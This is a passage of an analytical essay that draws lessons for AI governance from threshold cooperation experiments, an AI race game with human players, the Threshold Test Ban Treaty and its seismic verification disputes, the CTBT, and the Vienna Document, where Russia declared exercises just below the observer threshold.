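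Suppose the other nine players have contributed their share and the tenth is thinking of keeping one expensive chip. That would save €0.95, which is the chip's price minus the €0.05 it would have returned. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and would otherwise reach 150, keeping the chip costs the player €15. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a range of $w$ chips, and the group is aiming for the top of that range, one missing chip raises the chance of the loss by only $1/w$. Contributing remains worthwhile for the player only if

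$$w \le \frac{X}{c-b} = \frac{15}{1-0.05} \approx 15.8,$$

where $X$ is the loss, $c$ the cost of an expensive chip and $b$ the return on it. Barrett, whose theory the experiments test, describes the danger itself as enforcing the agreement when the threshold is certain. Once the range is too wide, keeping the chip is the better gamble.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with ten groups for each of five ranges.

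| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With the range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance. With the range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. Cooperation thus broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the formula predicts. (The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that the two papers probably share those sessions, so they should not count as separate confirmations.)

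The same formula suggests that Barrett and Dannenberg tested review where cooperation was already likely to fail. The loss in their experiment was €20, and the threshold could lie anywhere within a range of 50 chips, more than twice the roughly 21 that the formula allows. They did not test whether grades would help groups that know the threshold, though those groups need little help.

Uncertainty does less damage when people play repeatedly. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people in Australia played in groups of six. Each player received $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After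 five rounds, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 or $108–$132.

Groups that knew the threshold contributed $119 on average, and those that stayed uncertain throughout contributed $101, a much smaller drop than in the one-round games. Their average chances of avoiding the loss were 90% and 42%. The wider warning made no real difference, with a 38% chance of avoiding the loss. The narrower warning raised contributions significantly in the second half of the game. Groups that received it had a 61% chance of avoiding the loss, but with only ten groups in each condition, that higher chance could be luck. Only two of these ten groups contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, although it would have cost each player less than $2 more on average. Most aimed near the middle of the range, where the chance of a disaster was about 50%.

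In these games the players knew how likely each possible threshold was. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Provision of Public Goods*, also tested groups that did not know these odds, and found that cooperation suffered particularly badly. Groups coped better if their members signalled early that they were willing to contribute.

AI developers are closest to that last situation. They know exactly where a compute threshold lies, but not how much compute or capability would make a model catastrophically dangerous. The 150-chip limit worked because everyone knew that a €15 loss began just below it. A threshold of $10^{25}$ operations is equally precise, but no known danger begins there. Cooperation in the one-round game failed when the threshold was uncertain by 7% either way. The thresholds for banning large training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the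 bill by Sanders and Casar, both described earlier, differ by a factor of ten.

Restraint can still make sense under uncertainty if the potential loss is large enough, because the tolerable range in the formula grows with the size of the loss. With the range of 100 to 200 chips, contributing would have been worthwhile if each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15. A developer convinced that crossing some unknown point would kill everyone should therefore hold back even when very unsure where that point is. But the experimenters told every player that the loss was real and how big it was, while AI developers disagree about both. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so even a vague warning may encourage some restraint.

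The games are also too optimistic as a model of AI development because players' chips are added together, so a generous player can partly make up for a selfish one. If one developer can build a dangerous system alone, restraint by all the others does not compensate.

### A race between two companies

In a public-goods game, a player who withholds a contribution saves money but does not beat anyone. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points,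 and tied players won 50 each.

Unsafe choices created a risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, 64% of choices were Unsafe in the 10% version and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% versions and found none. They added the 10% version later and recruited a larger share of its players from South Africa, so the drop from 64% to 56% may not be entirely due to the higher risk.

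The payoffs show why a severe private risk did not stop the race. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But if one player always chooses Safe, the other can win by choosing Unsafe in a single round, which carries a 10% risk of setback and raises that player's expected payoff from 59 points to about 99. Each player therefore gains by being slightly less safe than the other, and both lose heavily if they keep undercutting each other.

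Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simplest analysis that includes both players' previous moves, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds by a factor of about 2.4. The evidence for the effect named in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared in simpler analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han had not preregistered predictions of any of these patterns.

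The game had no pledge, reporting duty or agreed limit, so it cannot show whether any of these would have helped. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency and monitoring among other possible remedies and leave testing them to later work. But players already saw their rival's choice, position and accumulated risk after every round, and still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Monitoring could have told them little more, so any improvement would probably have to come from a promise or a penalty.

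## Nuclear test limits observed without ratification

Unlike the players in that race, the United States and the Soviet Union had made each other promises, and for more than fourteen years they observed a limit on nuclear tests that neither had ratified. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT and roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries observed the cap from 1976, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until September 1990. Until then the cap was in effect voluntary. Each side monitored it from outside the other's territory, and they had agreed no penalty for exceeding it.

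### Why 150 kilotons

Nixon and Brezhnev had hoped to announce limits on their missile forces at their Moscow summit. When that proved impossible, they wanted a quick agreement on testing to show that the summit had succeeded, according to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993). The director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and in Moscow Nixon proposed 100. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because he had learned overnight that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger would accept nothing lower.

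Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits, so verification does not explain the choice. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 kilotons was chosen mainly because it would disturb the US weapons programme least. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage. The United States could hardly carry out larger tests anyway, because large explosions in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas and the alternative site, on the Alaskan island of Amchitka, raised political and environmental problems. The Soviet Union could still use Novaya Zemlya, a remote Arctic island where US analysts thought it had tested at up to about 3,000 kilotons.

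The treaty took effect only in April 1976, to allow time for a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals. Both countries used the delay to conduct tests above the coming limit. American designers tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times that limit. On the Soviet side, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, counts several explosions of 500 kilotons or more on Novaya Zemlya between the signing and the start date. The director of Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, told the Senate in 1987 that the last large US tests had provided enough data to certify warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles. A government that announced a limit on AI training two years in advance would give developers a similar reason to hurry.

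Over the next fourteen years the United States carried out about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278. The limit reduced the size of the explosions, but weapons development went on. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reported that the existing test treaties had not prevented new types of warheads and bombs. High yields were becoming less important because missiles were more accurate and designers had become better at extrapolating from smaller tests.

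The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that the treaty forced the United States to use older designs for the MX and Trident II warheads, because only those had been tested at full yield. Heritage, a conservative think tank, wanted larger tests to resume, so it had reason to stress the damage. Still, the Livermore director's testimony shows that these warheads did depend on tests from before the limit's start date. The limit probably held back some improvements to high-yield weapons, a real but narrow effect on capability.

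### What a signature required

Signing the treaty did not bring it into force, but it created a lesser duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Neither country ever said it would not ratify, and both said they were complying. A 500-kiloton test would plainly have defeated the purpose of a 150-kiloton limit, but neither side could insist on the provisions that depended on ratification. Van der Vink and Paine therefore overstate the point in saying that the treaty "technically entered into force" when the leaders signed it.

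One of those provisions was an exchange of data, including the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area. The data would have helped each side measure the other's explosions. Senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately, but without ratification it would not receive data that could improve its measurements. The exchange finally took place in June 1988. Heritage objected that the Soviet Union could supply false yields, and the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that many experts questioned the value of data that nobody could check.

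Because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. This allowance made the limit more realistic but a little less precise.

### Estimating yield from seismic waves

A 150-kiloton explosion registers on seismometers around the world whether or not the country testing it cooperates. Seismologists average the readings of many stations to find the explosion's magnitude $M$, a logarithmic measure of the size of its waves. They then work out its yield $q$, in kilotons, from

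$$M = A + B \log_{10} q + \text{correction}.$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ come from past explosions of known yield, and the correction accounts for differences in geology. The United States based its constants on its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, whereas the old, cold rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces larger waves in Kazakhstan, and a yield estimate without the correction will be too high.

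The problem had already appeared in an American test. In 1965 the United States set off LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton explosion, on Amchitka, where the rock also transmits seismic waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. If the Soviet Union had carried out the same test under the treaty, the uncorrected formula would have given a yield of twice the 150-kiloton limit, although the real yield was little more than half the limit.

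The US government kept its own values of $A$ and $B$ secret, but Sykes published an estimate for part of the Kazakh site:

$$M \approx 4.48 + 0.79 \log_{10} q.$$

About 0.35 of the constant 4.48 is the correction relative to Nevada. Because the scale is logarithmic, leaving out this correction nearly triples the estimated yield.

| Correction applied | Estimate for a true 150-kiloton test | Smallest test that appears to break the limit |
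|---|---|---|
| None | About 420 kilotons | About 54 kilotons |
| Half | About 250 kilotons | About 90 kilotons |
| Full | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

### The charge of "likely" violations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitors nuclear tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers unanimously agreed that the formula needed a correction, but they chose one about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. As the middle row of the table illustrates, this caution makes many legal tests look like violations. For most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the treaty.

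Heritage gave the opposite account, in which the Carter White House ordered a new method of estimating yields in 1977 to make Soviet violations disappear, and the Soviet Union then nearly doubled the size of its tests. Heritage argued that the new method's correction does not affect comparisons between explosions at one site. It reasoned that if the later tests were legal, the earlier ones must have been below 75 kilotons, and said the idea that Moscow had used only half its allowance for almost three years "strains credulity".

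The argument about comparisons is sound, but the conclusion does not follow. LONGSHOT had shown the need for a correction a decade before Carter took office. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan, which would explain the increase there. Sykes later estimated that no Soviet test at Shagan River, the part of the Kazakh site with the largest explosions, exceeded 120 kilotons between July 1973 and June 1979. Although it seemed odd in Washington, the Soviet Union apparently did stay well below the limit there for the first three years.

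Random error also caused confusion. American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and three such tests had about one chance in 64,000 of all doing so. But if a country carried out twenty tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92% chance that at least one would measure 225 or more, so a country that always tested at the limit would almost certainly appear to break it.

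With the full correction, the record looked very different. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that about as many American tests did. The six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged 149.7 kilotons. All the estimates were within the scatter the Office would expect if both countries were complying. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, had likewise blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for geology.

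These findings are less independent than they look. Van der Vink directed the congressional study before he wrote the 1993 article, and Sykes sat on its advisory panel and helped produce its figures for the six largest tests. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was helping monitor Soviet tests. But Livermore also concluded from its own statistics that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit, even though some of its senior staff complained that the treaty was holding back weapons design. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), which drew on classified estimates, ruled out any major violation but could not determine whether the Soviet Union had complied fully or committed a few slight breaches.

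President Reagan wanted a more direct measurement, called CORRTEX, in which the explosion's shock wave crushes an electrical cable in a nearby hole. When Soviet scientists came to Nevada in 1988 to see it used on an American test, it measured the yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department said the explosion was within the limit. That was probably true, because CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30%, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had put the yield at 140 kilotons.

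Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a complete test ban deliberately prolonged the dispute about verification. They cite a former Pentagon official who wrote that some in the government valued CORRTEX because it was useless for monitoring a ban on all tests. New verification rules in 1990 allowed on-site measurements of tests above 50 kilotons and inspections of tests above 35. The treaty entered into force that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

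### What the cluster near 150 kilotons proves

The yields of Soviet tests at Shagan River between 1976 and mid-1988 cluster around 40, 88 and 138 kilotons. Sykes attributes the cluster at 138 mainly to the treaty limit of 150 kilotons, and describes a similar American peak just below 150. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder attributed the American peak partly to strategic weapons tested at reduced yield because their full yield would have exceeded the limit. Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, found that the seven largest Soviet tests up to 1982 had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons.

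The change in testing after the 150-kiloton limit began is stronger evidence that the limit mattered than the clustering of Soviet tests near it. Before April 1976, both countries had tested at several times 150 kilotons. Neither is known to have done so afterwards, and American designers reduced some yields to comply. Soviet tests also clustered at 40 and 88 kilotons, where there was no limit, perhaps because particular weapons had those yields, so clustering alone would not prove that the limit had an effect.

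The cluster is less useful for detecting small violations. Five Soviet tests had average estimates between 157 and 170 kilotons. Sykes considers all of them consistent with compliance but says the estimates cannot rule out an excess of 10% or less. A secret Soviet limit of 160 kilotons instead of 150 would have produced much the same pattern.

It also leaves open why both sides stopped where they did. Fear of an American response is a weak explanation for Soviet restraint. The United States kept observing the limit while accusing the Soviet Union of likely violations, and Heritage complained that the only American response was a series of ineffectual protests. The accusations also did little to reward compliance, because the Soviet Union was probably complying and was accused anyway.

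The limit's small burden better explains why both countries observed it. The Senate committee observed that tests below 150 kilotons could meet most needs, and both countries had already carried out their most urgent large ones. According to the committee, cheating by muffling a 300-kiloton explosion in a huge underground cavity would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the test might still be discovered. Openly abandoning the limit would also have freed the other side to do the same. The selection problem therefore partly applies, because the two governments chose a limit they could accept, but the limit still made them carry out smaller tests than they otherwise would have.

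### SALT II and the end of an informal limit

SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, had a similar legal status but did not last as long. President Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to suspend consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, yet in 1982 he said the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

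In 1985 Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle a Poseidon missile submarine so that a new Trident submarine would not take the United States over one of the SALT II treaty's limits. This is better evidence of restraint than a lack of violations, because he gave up a weapon that the navy already had. Soviet compliance was less complete. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 missile launchers and bombers when it signed, and never reduced them to the 2,250 that the treaty would have required if it had entered into force. The United States also accused it of deploying a prohibited new type of missile, a danger that Heritage had warned of in 1984.

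In May 1986 Reagan announced that the SALT II treaty would no longer determine American forces, citing Soviet violations. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if both countries had ratified it. That November the US Air Force put into service one more bomber carrying cruise missiles than the limits allowed. The Soviet government condemned the move but said it would stay within the limits for the time being. The United States had kept its promise to observe the limits only as long as Reagan thought it worthwhile, and it was able to exceed them without provoking an immediate matching increase.

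### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

Attempts to stop testing altogether began with unilateral pauses. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Reagan declined, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. Van der Vink and Paine count 61 Soviet and 62 American tests from 1984 to 1987, even though the Soviet pause lasted about nineteen months. The Soviet Union paused again in October 1991. This time France joined, in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed a moratorium that autumn. President Yeltsin of Russia had meanwhile ordered preparations for two to four tests in case the moratorium ended.

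The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. It can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a short guide in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that 179 countries have ratified it, including 35 of the 44. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, though it remains a signatory.

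Article 18 is harder to apply here than it was to the threshold treaty. The duty ends when a signatory makes clear that it will not join, and Kommersant reports that the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification. It is debatable whether that statement ended the American obligation or only postponed a decision.

Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) reports more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since. In the second figure, explosions set off almost together count as one test. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998. Since then only North Korea is known to have tested, six times between 2006 and 2017.

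The contrast is large, but the treaty explains only part of it. The countries that tested after 1996 had all refused to sign. France and China each carried out a final series of tests before signing, much as the superpowers had hurried to finish their large tests before April 1976. The established nuclear powers also had data from earlier explosions, hundreds of them in some cases, so they had less to lose by stopping than a newcomer did.

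The treaty's monitoring network works even though the treaty is not in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty, describes the network in Chernenko's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview for Kommersant. More than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are ready. They detect waves in the ground, oceans and atmosphere and sample the air for radioactive particles. Russia operates the 32 facilities on its territory and still sends their data to Vienna, where all 188 signatories can use them.

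Good monitoring did not deter North Korea from testing nuclear weapons. The monitoring network detected all six of its tests, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but the tests continued for eleven years. North Korea was almost certain to be detected and likely to face a response, so it evidently valued the weapons more than it feared the penalties. Public condemnation of India's tests also did not stop Pakistan from conducting its own within three weeks.

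Until the treaty enters into force, its inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site and can only practise. In November 2026 about 250 experts, including Russians, took part in a simulated inspection in Namibia with some 150 tonnes of equipment. It was the third such large exercise, after those in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

The lack of inspections matters most for very small explosions. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon explained that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but President Putin told officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. In February 2026 a US official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a secret explosive test in June 2020 and muffling it to weaken its seismic waves. China denied it. Floyd said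 the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that it could detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT. That threshold is 1/300 of the old 150-kiloton limit, but a ban on all explosions also covers smaller ones. A limit of zero prevents disputes over whether a test was slightly too large, but countries can still disagree about whether a test took place.

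*Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, urged the nuclear powers to keep their voluntary moratoria on testing. He called it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests and warned that Russia would have to take proportionate countermeasures if the United States or anyone else tested. An American president considering a test must therefore weigh what the United States would learn from it against what Russia would learn from a Russian test.

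## Notice of military exercises and missile launches

The Vienna Document, the main European agreement on military exercises, mostly requires states to notify each other of large exercises in advance, whereas the test treaties limit or ban explosions. It is politically but not legally binding on the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States, Russia and Belarus. The first version dates from 1990 and the current one from 2011.

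During the Cold War, NATO and the Warsaw Pact held exercises large enough to hide preparations for an attack. In a 2010 article, the OSCE wrote that the Vienna Document was originally meant to provide early warning, not to limit how many forces a state could keep in one place. A separate treaty, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. The Vienna Document could therefore succeed without making any exercise smaller, if it made a surprise attack harder.

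### What states have to report

Under the Vienna Document, a state must notify all the other participating states at least 42 days before an exercise involving 9,000 troops or more. At 13,000 troops, it must also invite observers. Large numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles or guns trigger the same duties, and the threshold for observers falls to 3,500 troops if they land from the sea, by helicopter or by parachute. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), a paper for a Russian think tank, describes an exception for exercises that commanders order without warning their own troops. The state need only notify the others when such an exercise begins, and it need not invite observers if the exercise lasts less than 72 hours.

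A state worried about unusual military activity can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it can call a meeting with the other state, and then one with all the members. States can also ask to inspect, but no state has to accept more than three inspections a year. The OSCE complained in 2010 that inspectors usually rushed to use these up in the first months of the year, which left none for later exercises. Russia normally holds its largest exercises in September.

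The Document contains no penalty for any of this. Its thresholds were also out of date because European armies had shrunk after the Cold War. The OSCE admitted that the dangerous deployments before Russia's 2008 war with Georgia were too small to require observers.

### Exercises declared just below the line

Russia holds one major exercise a year and rotates it between regions. Zapad ("west") and Kavkaz ("Caucasus") take place west of the Ural Mountains, in the part of Russia that the Vienna Document covers. Vostok ("east") and Tsentr ("centre") take place largely outside that area. NATO published the troop numbers Russia announced for each exercise, along with outside estimates.

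| Exercise | Announced | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz-2008 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Zapad-2009 | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| Kavkaz-2012 | 8,000 | None given |
| Zapad-2013 | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Kavkaz-2016 | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad-2017 | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |
| Vostok-2010 | 20,000 | None given |
| Tsentr-2011 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Vostok-2014 | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr-2015 | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |

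Russia reported fewer than 13,000 troops for all six exercises in the west and south, but for only one of the four held elsewhere. The bunching below 13,000 is in Russia's reported figures, not in the actual size of the exercises. The evidence that Soviet nuclear tests bunched near 150 kilotons is different, because it comes from measurements by foreign seismologists.

Some of the contrast comes from exaggeration in the east. In *Rehearsals for war*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, the Russian military analyst Aleksandr Golts doubts the official figure of 160,000 soldiers for a 2013 exercise there. To field the equipment it claimed, the defence ministry would have had to move at least 4,000 armoured vehicles and guns across Russia in two or three days. The ministry had a reason to inflate its figures for exercises that nobody could ask to observe and to understate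 them for the rest.

The estimates in the right-hand column also need care. The 40,000 for Kavkaz-2008 matches NATO's estimate of the force that entered Georgia days after the exercise ended, not a count of the exercise itself. The figure for Kavkaz-2016 probably comes from Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff. TASS (2016) quoted him as saying that more than 120,000 people had taken part, including officials and central bank staff. He said they took part at different times and in three military districts, with no more than 12,500 troops active in the Southern district at once. *Zapad-2017* (2017), a two-part commentary by Igor Sutyagin for RUSI, a London defence institute, says that Russia later admitted to 222,000. Sutyagin gives no source, so Gerasimov's figure is safer.

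The Document counts the troops involved at any one time, so if the 120,000 people really did take turns, Russia could have technically complied with the rule. Whether it did depends on how many were active at once across all three districts, and Gerasimov gave that number for only one district.

### How outsiders counted Zapad-2017

Russia and Belarus announced that 12,700 troops would take part in Zapad-2017, 300 fewer than the number that would have required observers. About 10,200 were to exercise in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia.

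In RUSI's *Zapad-2017*, Sutyagin estimated the size of the exercise before it began by matching the tanks, armoured vehicles and guns Russia had declared to particular army units and counting those units' soldiers. The equipment declared for Russian territory matched two regiments and a reconnaissance battalion, with about 4,700 soldiers rather than the declared 2,500. That difference alone would bring the total to about 14,900. Russia had also ordered 4,162 railway wagons, compared with 50 the year before, so he believed a tank division of about 9,600 was moving to Belarus and added it to his count. Airborne, Arctic and Baltic units whose commanders or ministers had mentioned the exercise brought his total to between 65,000 and 70,000.

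The first step is the most convincing, although a unit can bring all its tanks without all its soldiers. The claim about the tank division looks doubtful, because it would have meant nearly 20,000 troops in Belarus, and NATO later estimated that there were about 12,000.

Other estimates varied widely. Before the exercise, Poland expected around 100,000 Russian troops, Lithuania 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000. Space War's *40000 troops in Russian war games* reported that the American general Ben Hodges afterwards put the total at 40,000. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) cited one detailed assessment of about 48,000, of whom 23,000 were in the areas officially set aside for the exercise. Dmitry Gorenburg, an American analyst, told Business Insider's *Russia just finished the Zapad military exercises that freaked out NATO* (2017) that the official number was probably fairly accurate for Belarus and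 nearby parts of Russia. He thought the rest, perhaps 60,000 to 70,000 in all, belonged to other official exercises nearby.

The dispute was therefore mainly about where one exercise ended and another began, and less about how to count soldiers. The National Interest's *The Other Russian Military Exercises of Fall 2017* gives a total of nearly 150,000 troops for all the activities that Russia and Belarus reported, with some troops counted more than once, but describes most of that activity as unconnected with Zapad.

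### Two ways round the threshold

Splitting one exercise into several is easier to defend, because the Vienna Document counts troops who take part in the same exercise under a single command. According to Sutyagin, Russia ran the Osen-2009 exercise under one plan but declared it as three. In February 2014, shortly before it annexed Crimea, Russia also used the exception for unannounced exercises. The defence minister announced a surprise inspection of 150,000 troops, but his deputy said that only 38,000 of them counted under the Document, and for only 72 hours. According to Golts, Russia then declared the inspection over but left troops near the Ukrainian border, where each unit was supposedly carrying out its own exercise, too small to require observers.

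The definition of a single activity therefore mattered more than the choice of 13,000 over some other number.

Understating the number of troops is simpler but riskier, because someone may count them. By 2021 Russia had almost stopped hiding the overall size of Zapad. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021* puts Zapad-2021 at about 200,000 troops and reports that Gerasimov gave a figure of 20,000 for a single training ground. Belarus still declared no more than 12,800 troops for its part of the exercise, 2,500 of them Russian. Taranov (2025), in *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise*, checked the figure of 2,500 against the trains that had arrived. Their hundred passenger wagons could have carried 5,000 to 7,200 soldiers, at 50 to 72 per wagon.

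### The Russian position

Russian officials maintain that they have kept to the rules. The Russian ambassador to NATO complained to Voice of America (2017) that "NATO countries are counting all the military activities" in Russia as part of Zapad. The Document permits unannounced exercises and does not forbid a state from keeping an exercise to 12,700 troops. The National Interest (2016) reported that in August 2016 Russia told foreign military attachés about a surprise inspection it had declared at 8,000 troops, although it did not have to at that size.

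Russia also argues that Western governments became interested in stronger rules only when it suited them. It proposed updates several times before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had stopped implementing the treaty on conventional forces in 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023). When NATO later wanted to update the Document, Russia refused unless the alliance first gave up its policy of containing Russia. Shakirov, who broadly sympathises with the Russian view, lists what Moscow might ask for in return, including inspections of American missile defence bases and information about NATO's rotating forces and naval activity. He still advised Russia to hold at least one fully observed exercise as a gesture, after NATO officials complained that it had not held one above the threshold since 1991.

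Some of these complaints are reasonable, and the text really was weak on surprise inspections. But they do not excuse what happened in February 2022, when Russia and Belarus declared a force several times smaller than the one that arrived.

Sutyagin adds that Russia continued to receive full information about Western exercises while concealing its own. He thinks it feared losing that access, which would explain why it kept its declarations below the threshold instead of ignoring the rule. If so, Western states could have withheld the information, which might have hurt Russia, but they never did.

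### The request that Russia did not answer

In January 2022 Russian troops began arriving in Belarus for an exercise called Allied Resolve. Belarus said the exercise would involve no more than 9,000 troops, including 2,500 Russians, and so did not require notice. Taranov counts 638 passenger wagons, enough for about 32,000 to 46,000 Russian soldiers.

Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia demanded an explanation from Belarus, but their request "went nowhere", according to Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022). On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia to explain its build-up. Russia had not answered by the deadline two days later, and Ukraine called a meeting of all the OSCE states. Russia invaded on 24 February, partly from Belarus. It had suspended implementing the Vienna Document in January, citing the pandemic, and abandoned it for good in March,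 according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025).

Russia's silence was a warning, because a government with an innocent exercise can usually dispel suspicion by explaining it, while one preparing an attack cannot explain itself honestly. But Russia had for years also been evasive about exercises that led to nothing, which made its refusal to explain less informative. Suppose governments put the chance of an attack at 5%, and an attacker would always refuse to explain. If a peaceful state refuses only 20% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of an attack to about 21%. If a peaceful state refuses 80% of the time, the chance rises only to about 6%.

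Governments already knew of the danger without the Vienna Document, because the United States had been publishing intelligence about Russia's build-up for weeks and commercial satellites had photographed it. The procedure put Russia's refusal on record and gave Ukraine's allies another reason to prepare, which may have had some value, but it could not stop an army that was already in place.

Independent observers had no more success in 2014, when Ukraine invited a group of foreign military representatives to visit. Shakirov writes that they tried several times to enter Crimea, but unidentified armed men turned them away. He quotes the analyst Johan Engvall calling the Document a "fair-weather" tool.

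### Zapad-2025

Belarus first announced more than 13,000 troops for Zapad-2025, enough to require observers. In May 2025 it said it would cut the exercise by about half and move it away from the country's western border. Belarusian officials presented this as a way to reduce tension. They still offered to invite observers if NATO states invited Belarusians to their own exercises, and they accused Poland in particular of ignoring invitations. Poland had rejected a separate offer of mutual inspections near the border because it expected Belarusian inspectors to pass what they learned to Moscow. Officers from the United States, Turkey and Hungary attended the exercise in September.

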